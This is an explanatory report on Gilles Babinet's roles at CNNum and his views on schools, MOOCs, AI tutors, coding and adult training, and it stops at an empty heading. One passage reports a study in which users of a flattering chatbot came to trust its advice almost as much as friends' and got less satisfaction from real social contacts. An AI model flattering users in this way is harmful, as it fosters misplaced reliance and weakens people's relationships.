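# Gilles Babinet on education, digital skills and public understanding of AI

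## Babinet's roles and the texts that record his views

Gilles Babinet (born 1967) is a French entrepreneur and author who has advised public bodies on digital technology since the early 2010s. He founded his first company in 1989 and later built Musiwave, a mobile-music business. In 2011 he became the first president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the council that advised the French government on digital matters until 2025. Education has been one of his subjects ever since. He believes that digital technology, and now AI, requires different schools, different skills and a public that understands the technology.

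A MOOC (massive open online course) is an online course that anyone may join, usually for free. Data literacy is the ability to read, question and use data, which includes knowing where the data came from and what they cannot show. Lifelong learning means education and training throughout working life, after a first diploma. Non-cognitive skills are abilities such as empathy and cooperation, which Babinet says people learn through contact with others. Objectif IA is a free French online introduction to AI that dates from April 2020. Café IA is a French programme run by CNNum that holds local, informal discussions about AI for people with no prior knowledge.

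### What his posts allowed him to do

A presidential decree created CNNum in April 2011. The council could publish opinions on any question about how digital technology affects the economy and society, and the government could consult it on draft laws. It could not make rules or change curricula. Babinet was its president until 2012, and during that first term the council took up digital education, among other causes. He returned as vice-president in July 2018, under Salwa Toko, and became co-president with Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles in February 2021.

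By then the council had seventeen members appointed by the prime minister for two years, plus four members of parliament, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021), the minutes of a hearing on digital sovereignty. Government control over appointments had already caused a crisis in December 2017, when the council's president, Marie Ekeland, and 28 of the other 29 members resigned in a dispute over a request to remove one member, Rokhaya Diallo. Ekeland wrote that the way the council worked and the way its members were appointed could not guarantee its independence. Even so, the council sometimes contradicted ministers, as in 2019, when Babinet was vice-president and it criticised a bill on online hate.

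The two co-presidents told the deputies in 2021 that they wanted CNNum to take a "pas de côté", a step aside from the race to deploy technology, and to ask how that technology was affecting people. Mercadal-Delasalles said the council had no plans to answer each controversy unless the government asked it to. Babinet said he had been making the case for digital technology in education for years, including to politicians, and that it was still hard to "faire bouger les lignes" (to shift anything).

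In 2012 Fleur Pellerin, then minister for digital affairs, made Babinet France's Digital Champion to the European Commission, an ambassador's role with no vote. Revue Politique, which interviewed him nearly four years later, described the work as joining debates in Brussels on a common digital policy and promoting the benefits of a digital society in France and in Europe.

Institut Montaigne is a privately funded think tank with no official standing. It publishes proposals in the hope that governments will adopt them. Babinet has chaired working groups there, and his publisher's biography, Dunod's *Gilles Babinet*, lists him as the institute's adviser on digital questions. The institute can also offer courses directly to learners without waiting for a ministry. Its staff profile *Milo Rignell* mentions two such experiments, Objectif IA and a project on learning mathematics in primary school.

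According to his website, Gilles Babinet has also taught courses on digital transformation at institutions including Sciences Po, the business school HEC and INSP, which trains senior civil servants. He advises the heads of several very large companies, according to the same site, and sat on the board of the consultancy EY from 2013 to 2019. He therefore knows at first hand how organisations adopt new technology, but he has a professional interest in their doing so, which is relevant when he urges a school system to change.

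### From CNNum to CIANum

On 12 June 2025 Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced a successor to CNNum. ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* reported that Anne Bouverot, former special envoy for the AI Action Summit, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, would replace Mercadal-Delasalles and Babinet as co-presidents. Babinet left with a mission to extend Café IA nationwide.

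The new body, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum), differs from the old one on paper less than its new name suggests. It is still governed by CNNum's decree of December 2017, which the government amended on 4 September 2025, and its powers are still advisory. The French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council* explains that the government may consult it on any draft law or regulation in the digital field, and that the prime minister, the minister or a majority of its own members may ask it for an opinion. It has two co-chairs and fifteen members, and the appointed ones serve unpaid for two years, renewable once. Three seats now go to representatives of other advisory bodies, which cover economic analysis, digital ethics, and economic, social and environmental affairs.

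The emphasis did change. Bouverot and Poupard's council puts informing the government's decisions first among its tasks and draws up a yearly programme linked to the minister's priorities. In 2021, by contrast, Mercadal-Delasalles warned deputies that CNNum would not tackle platform regulation directly because the state already had experts for it.

Babinet is not among the seventeen listed members of the new Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, who took office in September 2025 for two years. His other roles in late 2026 are less certain. A-Speakers' *Gilles Babinet*, a speakers' bureau profile from early 2026, presents him as Digital Champion, leader of the national Café IA initiative and lecturer at HEC. But the profile is unreliable on dates, since one paragraph places his CNNum mandate in the past and another seems to treat it as current. Outgoing's *Conférence de Gilles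 Babinet*, which announces a free talk near Paris on 26 June 2026, repeats the Digital Champion title and the HEC post. These promotional texts make it likely that he still holds these roles, but they are not official confirmation.

### Which texts speak for him

With so many posts, Babinet's name is attached to a good deal of writing that he did not write, or did not write alone.

The views in the books and columns Babinet signed are the easiest to attribute to him. One example is his November 2015 column in the business daily *Les Échos*, which called for start-ups to be free to compete with the state employment agency. He is equally committed to what he co-wrote, such as his 2022 article on schools with Florence Rizzo, though outsiders cannot tell which of the two first had a given idea.

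Testimony to parliament is almost as good a record of Babinet's own views as a text he signed, although a council president may be speaking for his council. At a hearing in May 2021, he offered to speak "à titre personnel" (in a personal capacity) because CNNum had not yet taken a position on digital sovereignty. He used the phrase again later in the hearing when he called for a European defence capability independent of NATO.

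Joint hearings also make it easy to credit one witness with the other's words. Mercadal-Delasalles, not Babinet, said that children should start to grasp the reach of digital tools in primary school, and that this matters as much as reading, writing or counting. She also said she agreed with Babinet that debate would stay sterile until teachers gave up a black-and-white view of technology. But in the answer she was responding to, he had criticised the school as an institution and had not mentioned teachers.

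Reports from groups Babinet led are less direct evidence of his views. He steered Institut Montaigne's 2013 study *Pour un New deal numérique*, whose proposals included modernising public services, and he worked on the institute's 2017 report on universities. It is fair to hold the leader of such a group responsible for a report's general direction, but the individual statements are those of the group and its publisher.

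Council publications are the least direct record of Babinet's views, even those from his own terms. CNNum spoke as a body of some twenty or thirty people, and its agenda was wider than his. When a committee of the Assemblée nationale heard him as co-president on the right to information, the committee's chair, Isabelle Rauch, summed up the council's work as the attention economy, false information and the strain that digital technology puts on democracy, and did not mention schools. However, Babinet has described some council work as his own. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2025), the minutes of a round table held eight days before the minister announced CNNum's replacement, a deputy raised the idea of a free minimum internet service. Babinet referred her to "mes travaux" (my work) on digital poverty, which she could find on the council's website. A council text can thus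 be partly his, and readers can tell by whether he claims it.

In this report, "Babinet argues" therefore introduces claims from texts he signed, alone or with a named co-author, and remarks the minutes record him as making. Other claims are attributed to the group or council that issued them, unless he has adopted them in his own words.

The date of each text also matters, because Babinet has changed his mind. He began the 2025 round table by admitting an "erreur de jugement" (error of judgement). He had long believed that the internet would strengthen democracy, but events since around 2010 had gradually reversed that belief. He still saw some good in social networks as an alternative source of news, but thought the dangers were growing and that AI was making them worse. Hopeful passages in his early books are therefore weak evidence of what he thinks now.

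### *Jules Ferry 3.0* as a test

The document that puts most strain on the rule is CNNum's *Jules Ferry 3.0* (2014), a report on schools that borrows the name of the minister who made French primary education free and compulsory. It is a natural place to look for the educational ideas of CNNum's first president. It appeared in October 2014, two years after he had left the presidency and almost four before he came back as vice-president. Sophie Pène, a professor at Université Paris Descartes, led the working group of thirteen, which included the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul and the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. Babinet was not one of them. (The council's 2016 report on universities falls in the same gap.)

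The group met more than a hundred people over several months and made forty recommendations. It wanted schools to teach computing as a subject, with specialist teachers whom the state would recruit through new competitive examinations. It also wanted pupils to acquire digital literacy, which is broader than data literacy and means the knowledge, skills and methods that let a person take charge of their life in a digital society. It proposed a new general baccalauréat in digital humanities and 500 new doctoral theses a year on how digital technology changes learning. It asked ministries to study what teachers need before buying them equipment.

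The report expresses both wariness and admiration about MOOCs. It argues that these courses challenge traditional schools and take up a promise of equal access to knowledge that the schools have failed to keep. In 2014 it described the competition as still theoretical in France and Europe but already real in America and Asia.

Babinet made some similar points to the deputies in 2021. He too cited the international PISA survey of pupils' attainment as evidence that French schools do little for social mobility, and objected to treating digital technology as mere equipment. But he was more critical of the institution. *Jules Ferry 3.0* explicitly defends the national education service against the charge of conservatism, and holds that blaming the system's troubles on it would be a mistake. Babinet called the school a "heavy" institution that had digital technology forced on it during the pandemic,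 because it was unprepared and had missed the chance to rethink how it teaches.

One could reconcile the two positions, since the report is no less critical of results, but this overlap does not show which of the forty recommendations he would sign. The proposals are CNNum's, and they are a poor guide to individual opinion even for those who did sign. Pène wrote in her foreword that the members had started from very different positions and had come a long way to reach a text they could all support.

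The same reasoning applies to the end of his time there. In 2026 CIANum published a report on AI in education. The version on Vie publique makes eleven recommendations, including a national training programme for teachers and AI education from primary school onwards. The annexes to CIANum's *Sortir de la clandestinité* list a working group of four, including the economists Yann Algan and Antonin Bergeaud. Babinet had left CIANum by then and is not listed.

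### Education in *L'Ère numérique*

Babinet's own first book, *L'Ère numérique* ("The Digital Age"), came out nine months before *Jules Ferry 3.0*. It lists education and knowledge as separate fields among the five that digital technology disrupts, along with health care, the state and production.

That separation fits what he said seven years later, in 2021, when he predicted that digital technology would change people's relation to knowledge even more than Gutenberg's printing press had. Following the philosopher Michel Serres, he said that an event in ancient Sumer had altered the human mind as much. In the same hearing, he gave the school as his example of an institution that had not adapted. If knowledge is changing that fast and schools are not, the gap between them widens every year, which explains much of the urgency in his remarks on education.

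Babinet later wrote separate books on some of the other fields. The list on his website, *Discover Gilles Babinet's latest book, published in May 2023*, includes one on companies and platforms (2016) and one on public policy (2020), and a book on AI and the climate followed in 2024. None of these books is about education. Readers have to piece together his case on schools from part of one book, some articles and what he has told parliament, so the short article with Rizzo carries more weight than its length suggests.

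## How schools should teach

In March 2022, Babinet and Florence Rizzo, a social entrepreneur in education, argued for a different kind of teaching in *La deuxième révolution éducative*, a five-page article in the journal *Enjeux numériques*. They count free, compulsory schooling in the nineteenth century as the first educational revolution and free teaching over the internet as the second. They say the first began in Russia, probably a slip for Prussia.

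They argue that the internet can deliver a lesson to any number of people at almost no extra cost. Software can also let pupils work at their own pace and get feedback on their own mistakes, which they say helps pupils learn better and isn't possible in a crowded classroom. Since nearly all human knowledge is now online, they consider learning how to learn more important than storing facts. But they think non-cognitive skills still depend on contact with other people, so technology should help teachers do their work.

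Babinet and Rizzo make all of these claims themselves except the one about storing facts, which they attribute to the Indian computer scientist Sugata Mitra. They neither object to it nor repeat it in their conclusion.

### Free courses and the people who leave them

They cite an online course as evidence that teaching can spread so cheaply. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford, put a close copy of CS221, his course on AI, online for free. He and his co-founders at the start-up Udacity hoped for 1,000 students at most. According to Babinet and Rizzo, 135,000 had enrolled when classes began.

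They concede that Thrun did not transform higher education, and that on average more than 75% of the students in a MOOC leave before the end. They give no completion figure for CS221 and say only that tens of thousands were still taking it halfway through the year. At that average rate, fewer than 33,750 of its 135,000 students would have finished.

Thrun's course would have reached many people at almost any dropout rate. Even if 99 students in 100 had left, 1,350 would have finished, more than he had hoped would sign up. But the course is a much weaker model for schools. Babinet and Rizzo excuse the dropouts because signing up is free and easy, so many people join who lack the level or persistence to finish. That is a fair defence of a voluntary course, but a lycée that lost three pupils in four would close. A compulsory school exists largely for pupils who struggle in this way, so it cannot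 ignore them when measuring its success.

The enrolment figure also does not show who benefited. Thrun taught at Stanford level, so his students already needed to know a good deal of mathematics. The 33,750 could be people whom universities had shut out or graduates adding to their education, and only the first group would support the hope that free courses make education more equal.

Copying a lecture costs next to nothing, but Babinet and Rizzo admit that the providers were still looking for a way to fund the rest. Some sold certificates, and some universities charged for the second half of a course. Individual feedback from a language model costs more because every conversation uses computing power. In its 2026 report on AI in schools, CIANum calculated that matching what American firms spend on AI, as a share of payroll, would mean a subscription of about 70 euros a month for each teacher.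 That benchmark comes from offices and may be far too high for a classroom.

### Learning at one's own pace

Salman Khan, a former financial analyst, began by filming mathematics lessons for a young relative and putting them on YouTube. His Khan Academy now publishes in more than sixty languages. Babinet and Rizzo attribute its success to the control it gives pupils, who can make the teacher repeat a point as often as they like. They write that a pupil stops or restarts a video eleven times on average.

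Software can keep pupils on the basics until they master them, as a video game keeps a player on one level. It can also show the teacher where each pupil is stuck.

The eleven pauses show that pupils use the pause button, but those pupils may not have learned more than others who heard the same lesson at the teacher's speed. A lost pupil may pause as often as a careful one. The only learner's result reported in this part of the article comes from an email to Khan, written by a pupil who had caught up with the help of the videos and got into university.

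Babinet and Rizzo see engagement as the key to online teaching. Mary Burns is warier of it. She led the research for *Une nouvelle orientation pour les élèves dans un monde façonné par l'IA* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings, and told CIANum that the language app Duolingo is very good at keeping people engaged but that this does not necessarily lead to learning.

Lisa Bardach and colleagues offer firmer evidence in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems Need Teachers* (2025), which CIANum summarises. They analysed data from 194,000 pupils in Germany and the Netherlands who used tutoring software between 2016 and 2023. Pupils whose teachers guided them gave up later, stayed active longer and solved more problems. However, the more enthusiastic teachers may have had more motivated pupils, and solving more problems on a platform does not necessarily lead to better examination results.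 Still, the result favours Babinet and Rizzo's conclusion that software should support teachers, and it counts against Thrun's model, in which students work largely alone.

### Learning to learn, or learning by heart

In 1999 Mitra set up a computer with an internet connection in the southern suburbs of Delhi, in a place that only children could reach. He told the street children they could use it and left them alone with it. According to Babinet and Rizzo, the children soon started learning English because most of what they wanted to read was in English. Mitra repeated the experiment elsewhere with subjects such as genetics, and was astonished by how well the children grasped difficult ideas without a teacher.

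Mitra concluded that children spur one another on and that encouragement gets them through the hard parts, even when it comes from a grandmother who understands nothing of the subject. He also concluded that learning to be curious matters more than knowledge itself, and asked whether a company would hire anyone for being able to recite the multiplication tables.

The story as told is weak evidence, even for the lessons about method. It includes no test scores and no comparison with similar children who had a teacher. Children who lost interest could walk away, so the ones who impressed Mitra may already have been the most curious. Without the computer, a child on the street in Delhi may have had no lesson at all, whereas a French pupil would be in a classroom.

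The step from there to valuing curiosity over knowledge is even weaker, because an experiment on how children learn cannot settle what is worth learning. These children also had to learn some English first, since most of the web was useless to them without it. Khan's method also suggests that knowledge matters. Babinet and Rizzo take the eleven pauses as a sign that people need time to accumulate knowledge, and Khan's software holds pupils back until they have done so. It is hard to admire that method and also agree with Mitra that schools should stop having pupils accumulate knowledge.

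Cognitive psychology supports Khan here, because people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. A pupil who has to look up seven times eight while simplifying a fraction loses track of the fraction. Memorised knowledge also helps a pupil think of the right question to type and notice when the answer is wrong. The multiplication tables can therefore help someone learning algebra, even if an employer never asks for them.

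Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive scientist at the Collège de France, lists attention, active engagement, feedback on errors and consolidation as the four pillars of learning. He told CIANum that there is no deep learning without effort. This is a stronger argument against ready-made answers than against Mitra's approach, because the children he studied had to work hard for what they found out.

In *L'École et l'éducation face à l'intelligence artificielle*, Philippe Meirieu, an education researcher at the University of Lyon 2, traces the worry about storing knowledge outside the head to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where King Thamous objects that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of knowledge. Meirieu treats generative AI as one more stage in a process that runs from writing through books and libraries to the internet. Babinet's comparison with the printing press follows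 similar reasoning.

The use of calculators in schools is also the best reply to those who defend memorization, because pupils who did part of their arithmetic by machine still learned mathematics. France first allowed calculators in examinations in 1986 and brought them explicitly into primary-school mathematics in 2002. According to CIANum, a research review by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart had already found in 1986 that calculators had broadly positive effects on learning.

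CIANum concludes from this that what matters is how the tool, the curriculum and the examinations fit together. It also doubts that the precedent applies to language models, which can leave pupils feeling competent when they have understood nothing. This doubt seems right, because a chatbot can do a whole exercise, including deciding which steps to take, whereas a calculator does one step and leaves the pupil to decide what comes next.

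None of this counts against learning to learn as an aim. In *Intelligence artificielle, curiosité et éducation*, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer lists it with curiosity and critical thinking among the things education should give children. Oudeyer is a researcher at Inria, the French computer science institute, and scientific adviser to the education company EvidenceB. Only Mitra's ranking of curiosity above knowledge lacks support.

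### Classmates and teachers

Babinet and Rizzo want lessons that adapt to each child and also want children to learn empathy from one another. They do not discuss whether adaptive lessons could get in the way of this. Meirieu does, writing that the teaching machine is attractive because it seems to solve all the school's problems by at last separating instruction from socialisation.

The psychiatrist Raphaël Gaillard described to CIANum how the harm might arise. A child whose lessons are always tailored to them never has to wait for a slower classmate or wonder how someone else is thinking. Such a child might still recognise what others feel, but lack the patience to take it into account. He recommends much more group work alongside individual work. CIANum cites no study of pupils that tests his reasoning.

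The closest evidence comes from a study of adults, in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford and Stanford followed people's conversations with AI for three weeks. Those who talked to a flattering model became almost as willing to take advice from it as from friends or family, and got less satisfaction from their real social contacts. This is reason to be cautious about chatbots that flatter, though a mathematics tutor that keeps prompting students for the next step works rather differently.

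Babinet and Rizzo look to teachers for the answer. They write that public school systems may be rigid but are the only ones that manage to teach whole nations, and that the task is to support the millions of people who work in them. In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, only 9% of French respondents had received AI training in the previous year, against an average of 38%, and 14% had used AI in their work, against 41%. In December 2024, the education ministry's inspectors polled 5,000 French teachers and found that 91% already used AI, but only 3% used it regularly with their pupils. CIANum, which reports both surveys, calls the data fragmentary and sometimes contradictory.

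### A tutor for every pupil

The article came out eight months before ChatGPT. Teaching software could already choose a pupil's next exercise, but a language model can answer the pupil's own question, which is much closer to the individual feedback that Babinet and Rizzo hoped for. Educators have long held that one-to-one teaching works best, and Gaillard thinks generative AI might come close to it, provided it helps pupils without answering for them.

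Research has not yet shown that AI helps pupils learn. In 2026, Lily Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 818 academic articles on AI in schools and found only 20 studies that used a comparison group. CIANum concludes from this and two other large reviews that AI demonstrably helps teachers, but that the balance of benefit and risk for pupils is not yet established. One randomised trial in British schools, by the Education Endowment Foundation, found that ChatGPT cut teachers' lesson-planning time by about 30%, but this result does not show what their pupils learned.

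Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded people's brain activity while they worked. According to CIANum's summary, participants who revised with a language model retained 12% of the content, while those who used other methods retained 89%. However, the study's title describes the task as essay writing. People who let a machine draft their essay may well remember little of it, but that isn't evidence about how much students would learn from a tutor designed to withhold the answer.

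CIANum places its hopes in tutors of that kind, which it calls "Socratic". Its example is Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which is not available in France. A pupil who asks for the solution to a problem gets a question about the underlying idea, such as how the numerator relates to the denominator. If that fails, Khanmigo gives a clearer hint, then part of the explanation and finally the full reasoning. A pupil can therefore get the full reasoning by guessing repeatedly, which is presumably why the teacher can read the conversations.

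CIANum reports that specialised tutors with such safeguards do clearly better than general chatbots. But if general chatbots harm pupils, doing better than them doesn't show that a tutor helps. Schools need to know whether the tutor works better than an ordinary lesson or an hour with a textbook. Some educators would rather avoid generative models in class altogether. Michael Zeyringer, who runs an AI observatory in eastern France, has more confidence for now in older adaptive software, which selects exercises based on a pupil's past answers.

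Babinet and Rizzo also expected adaptive teaching to make up for cultural, economic and social differences between pupils. CIANum finds that AI does not reduce inequality by default. It cites OECD observations that strong pupils tend to use AI to improve their work, while struggling pupils tend to use it instead of doing the work themselves. If so, a tool open to everyone could widen the gap, much as a free course may mainly help people who are already well prepared.

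South Korea has tried adaptive teaching on a national scale. It put nearly a billion dollars over three years into textbooks with built-in AI, certified 76 of them and brought them into classrooms in March 2025. By August a change in the law had demoted them to supplementary material, and the share of schools using them fell from 37% to 19% within six months. The reversal was a political decision, made before anyone could have known whether the books improved learning.

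Brookings is more pessimistic than CIANum. After a year's study, it concluded that generative AI's risks to pupils tend to outweigh its benefits on its present course, though it thinks that course can still be changed. It reviewed more than 400 studies and gathered the views of over 500 people in 50 countries, so its conclusion is partly a collective judgement about the future.

### Homework and examinations after ChatGPT

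Babinet's 2021 testimony to deputies and his 2022 article predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what he thinks of homework that a machine can write. His warning about AI at the 2025 round table concerned democracy and the news. CIANum's report came out after his co-presidency had ended, so it isn't evidence of his view either.

The report starts from the fact that pupils already use AI, mostly out of their teachers' sight. A French Senate report estimated in 2024 that 90% of pupils in *seconde*, the first year of lycée, had used it for homework. CIANum proposes "dual education", in which pupils would use AI tools made for schools in some lessons and work without AI in others to consolidate the basics, including memorisation. Teachers would decide when to use each approach. Babinet and Rizzo would presumably welcome the trust in teachers, but the time reserved for memorisation fits badly with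 the opinion they quote from Mitra.

A committee of educators, psychologists, AI ethics experts and teachers' representatives would award a national label to Socratic applications, so that teachers know which ones to trust. CIANum also wants an independent body to evaluate every AI tool that pupils use, starting with whether it improves learning. A label awarded before those evaluations could cover a tool's design and handling of data, but not its results.

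CIANum wants marks that count to be based once again mainly on supervised classwork, done without AI and on topics that pupils do not know in advance. It also wants more oral examinations and group projects. In *Avec l'intelligence artificielle, c'est le modèle politique de notre école*, Meirieu describes people who fear cheating on an industrial scale and are similarly looking for ways to assess more closely how a pupil reached a result. Supervised tests on unannounced topics would make what pupils remember count for more, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the internet has made memorising obsolete.

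Software that claims to detect AI-written text is too unreliable to prove that a pupil used AI, and the education ministry advises against it because it can penalise honest pupils. When the CNED, France's public distance-learning service, suspects that pupils used AI to get their coursework marks for the baccalauréat, it calls them to an oral test, and the new mark replaces the old one. Its deputy director, Jérôme Villot, told CIANum that pupils do better in the oral.

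## Which skills to teach, from coding to training for adults

"Digital skills" can mean using tools such as a spreadsheet, writing programs, reading and questioning data (data literacy), or judging what to believe and share online. Since 2013, Babinet or a group he led has called for teaching each of these skills. The calls to teach tools, data literacy and judgement apply to everyone. He brings up programming mostly when discussing jobs, although in 2025 he also wished that lawmakers thought more like programmers.

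### Two tasks for universities

Much of the evidence comes from *Enseignement supérieur et numérique* (2017), an Institut Montaigne report by a working group that Babinet chaired with Edouard Husson, then vice-president of the Paris university PSL. Both chairs signed the preface. The group included staff of IBM, Microsoft, Cisco and the cloud company OVH. Its general rapporteur worked for EY while Babinet sat on EY's board. These firms sell digital technology or advice on it, so they stood to gain if France trained more people to use it.

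Nearly 90% of French master's graduates had a job thirty months after graduating, but the group doubted this could last as technology changed most occupations. It thought universities did not even teach basic tools properly. France came sixteenth of 28 countries in the European Commission's index of digital performance, and its universities faced 350,000 more students in 2025 than in 2015.

In *Higher Education*, a short article that followed in July, Babinet and Husson (2017) argued that universities should train more graduates for digital jobs and adapt the whole system to a society in which people need critical thinking, anticipation and creativity. Much of that adaptation involves learning to learn, a subject Babinet took up again with Rizzo in 2022.

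The two tasks compete for the same teachers and hours. The group wanted universities to teach fundamentals and refresh them throughout working life, while companies trained people for particular jobs. It also rejected the idea that courses could match jobs one for one. Yet its seventh proposal would steer students towards the courses with the best economic and social results. A university that depends on such results has little reason to protect its philosophy department, even though the group insisted that the economy had never needed advanced humanities graduates more.

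The second task also stayed vague. The group never explained in its ten proposals how a university would teach creativity or know whether students had become more creative. It came closest in the sixth, where it called for teaching on the law, ethics and security of digital technology, including data protection.

Institut Montaigne also made proposals on data and tailored courses. It wanted reliable data to guide the contracts between universities and the state, and the state would then supervise universities less closely. Students would build a personal database and keep adding to it at work. The institute expected this to bring them back to training from time to time. Advisers could use the database to find gaps in a person's knowledge, but employers could also use it to reject applicants who have those gaps.

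The group expected tailored courses to reduce dropout. It also asked whether software that guides students through online exercises, using a method inspired by ants, should aim for the best overall exam results or the most learning by each student. A program built for exam results would concentrate on students near the pass mark and neglect those far above or below it. Anyone designing an AI tutor now faces the same choice.

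On basic tools, the group welcomed Pix, a free public platform that was about to replace France's older computing certificates, but complained that it tested people without teaching them. The group wanted volunteer universities to add lessons, games and group work, because it considered collaboration a central digital skill. It also praised the online game *World of Warcraft* for teaching players to cooperate.

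### The missing specialists

Babinet and Husson supported the first task with a European Commission forecast that 800,000 technology jobs would be vacant in Europe by 2020. Elsewhere in the 2017 report, the group gives the Commission's figure as 750,000. It adds that 42% of French companies that had tried to recruit technology specialists in 2015 had trouble filling the posts, compared with 38% across the EU. French schools were training about 1,500 data scientists a year, but various studies put the need at 5,000 or more.

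But the group also mentioned, in passing, that several professional organisations put unemployment among computing workers above the national average. It took this as a sign that France was not using its digital potential. A less convenient explanation is that the available workers lacked the skills employers wanted, or perhaps would not accept the salaries on offer. In that case, some of the shortage would have persisted however many graduates the universities produced.

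French employers were still short of computing staff in 2022. *Mobiliser et former les talents du numérique*, a later Institut Montaigne note on training needs, counted 70,000 people who had entered digital occupations that year, 30,000 of them from other careers. It estimated that France would have to train at least 130,000 people in 2030. This suggests that Babinet and Husson were right about the direction, at least for France. It cannot confirm their figure, because theirs is for vacant jobs in Europe and the note's is for people to be trained in France.

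The same note says that AI is automating some skills, "l'écriture de code informatique avant tout" (writing computer code above all), but still recommends that France double its training capacity by 2030. That target now looks doubtful, because AI agents can write whole programs from a request in ordinary language, and many new programmers learned their trade by writing routine code.

Cheaper software could also create more demand for it. Olivier Ezratty, a former developer, made this point in *Le mythe de la fin du développement logiciel* (2019), published on his blog, Opinions Libres. He wrote that people had predicted the end of programming since the 1980s, but each gain in productivity had come with a larger market. His history is sound, but the tools he had in mind helped developers write code and did not replace much of their work. Babinet and Husson's second task has therefore held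 up better than their first, since someone still has to decide what a program should do and notice when it doesn't do it.

### Coding for every child

Babinet himself says little about programming in these texts. Babinet (2013), in *Pour un « New Deal » numérique*, complained that computing lessons in French schools stopped at word processing, or at best the internet. He is the study's named author, with help from Frédéric Créplet, so it reflects his own views more closely than the 2017 report does. He also listed programming, design, mathematics and the social sciences among the skills needed to work with open public data. He and Husson did not mention coding in their preface or their article, and their group did not call for teaching it in any of its ten proposals.

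The group did admire coding schools. One of these, called 42, is a free school that the telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel co-founded in 2013. Its students learn from projects and from one another, with a teaching team of seven for three year groups of more than 800. According to the school, nearly 40% of them do not have the baccalauréat. But of 70,000 people who apply, only 3,000 reach the last stage of selection, four weeks of work at 15 to 17 hours a day. Anyone who gets through that would probably learn to program almost anywhere, so 42 is a poor guide to what a whole population can learn.

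France had meanwhile decided to teach some coding to all children. It entered the primary and lower secondary curriculum in September 2016, and Le Figaro (2019) found the results patchy. In a 2018 survey of 578 primary teachers, 45% said they did not teach coding.

Jean-Rémi Girard, president of the teachers' union Snalc, told the newspaper that pupils first needed reading, writing, mathematics, history and the arts, and that the timetable had no room for more. He called "code for all" a stupid slogan. He added that most primary teachers lacked the knowledge to teach coding, because neither their recruitment examination nor their later training covered it. Training could give teachers that knowledge, but coding would still compete with the basics for time unless it also helped pupils learn them.

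There is little sign that learning to code improves children's results in other subjects. *Le Figaro* described an Italian study in which 150 children aged 7 to 9 used Scratch, a programming language for beginners, for at least two hours a day over several weeks. Their results in other subjects did not improve.

Cnesco, a French body that reviews research on schools, was more cautious in *Quels sont les enjeux de l'enseignement de l'informatique à l'école ?* (2025). Pupils aged about 9 to 11 can certainly learn some computing, but researchers have not established that this helps them reason better in other areas. Studies in the 1980s and 1990s were mostly disappointing, and the idea returned in 2006 as "computational thinking" without new evidence. Cnesco compares it to the old belief that Latin was good for the mind in general. The question is still open, because researchers have reported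 gains in planning and impulse control in a few recent experiments. Lessons that combine computing with another subject usually teach pupils something of both, but they can teach the other subject less well than an ordinary lesson would.

Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, said in 2019 that teaching children to code was a waste of time because the skill would soon be obsolete, according to a press report quoted in Ezratty's post. Ezratty replied that he had started with punched cards and that most of the programming languages he learned had disappeared, but what he learned from the first ones had helped him with all the others. That is one man's experience, and he made a career in technology. Ezratty wasn't keen on teaching programming to very young children either.

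Schleicher's forecast about writing code looks better today than in 2019, but it matters less for schools than it seems to. Cnesco points out that schools do not teach writing to produce novelists, and that becoming a programmer takes several years of study after the baccalauréat. Teaching ten-year-olds to code was therefore never going to fill the jobs that Babinet and Husson worried about. The better reason to teach it is that pupils who have built a simple algorithm can understand that a search engine returns what its designers decided to look for, rather than "the" answer. This supports Babinet's 2013 complaint, since pupils who learn only word processing never find that out.

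### Data before code

Schleicher said he would much rather teach data science or computational thinking. His view on data is close to that of Babinet's 2017 group, which wanted pupils to start analysing and summarising data in *collège*, the French lower secondary school for ages 11 to 15. The group complained that French pupils were well behind pupils in Korea, Australia and northern Europe in digital skills. It wanted university students to learn about data ethics and the difference between sharing data and opening them to everyone.

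The group's figures would make good teaching material. The 42% covers only French companies that had tried to hire a specialist, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that two in five of all French companies could not find one. Pupils can spot this mistake without knowing how to program if they are in the habit of asking whom a survey counted. They could practise this in mathematics, geography or history, so Girard's objection about time is weaker against data literacy than against coding. Data literacy still requires teachers who are comfortable with statistics.

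### Training for adults, and who would pay

Babinet's first proposals for adults were aimed at public officials. According to Institut Montaigne's summary of the 2013 study, he wanted the schools that train senior civil servants to make courses on digital technology compulsory, and the training of local elected officials to treat the subject as a priority. In 2025, he told deputies that a legislator with a "pensée orientée code" (code-minded thinking) would have written better rules on cookies, letting people set their preferences once in the browser instead of clicking "accept" on every site.

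The 2017 group argued that universities should offer training throughout working life because employees' skills were going out of date faster. France spent almost 32 billion euros a year on adult training and apprenticeships, of which universities received about 400 million, little more than 1%. The government had set universities a target of 1.5 billion by 2020.

The group expected universities to pay for this by winning a larger share of the existing market, with employers as customers, and did not propose a new fund. It reported that every company it interviewed wanted closer links with universities. It also suggested regional academies of management and digital technology, run with the private sector, and a European "digital passport" in which people could record what they had learned.

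A company can say yes in an interview without committing any money, though, and employers have little reason to pay for the kind of training the group wanted universities to offer. The group wrote that the faster technology changes, the more people need a stable base of general culture and scientific knowledge. But employees can take general knowledge with them to a competitor, so their employer would rather pay for training in its own systems. People without a job, who may need the training most, have no employer to pay for it.

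The group had an example of another way to fund courses but did not build on it. Simplon, a network of coding schools that also began in 2013, recruits from poor neighbourhoods, and 60% of its students have no qualification above the baccalauréat. Its courses are free because the national employment agency, France's collective training funds, donations and its own sales help pay for them.

Free online courses are cheaper still. By Babinet's 2013 count, nearly 160,000 people joined Stanford's online AI course, and six months later 7,000 of them had reached at least the level of the hundred or so students in the lecture hall. That is an excellent result for one course, but a success rate below one in twenty is too low for a country that wants to retrain its workforce.

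### What young people see online

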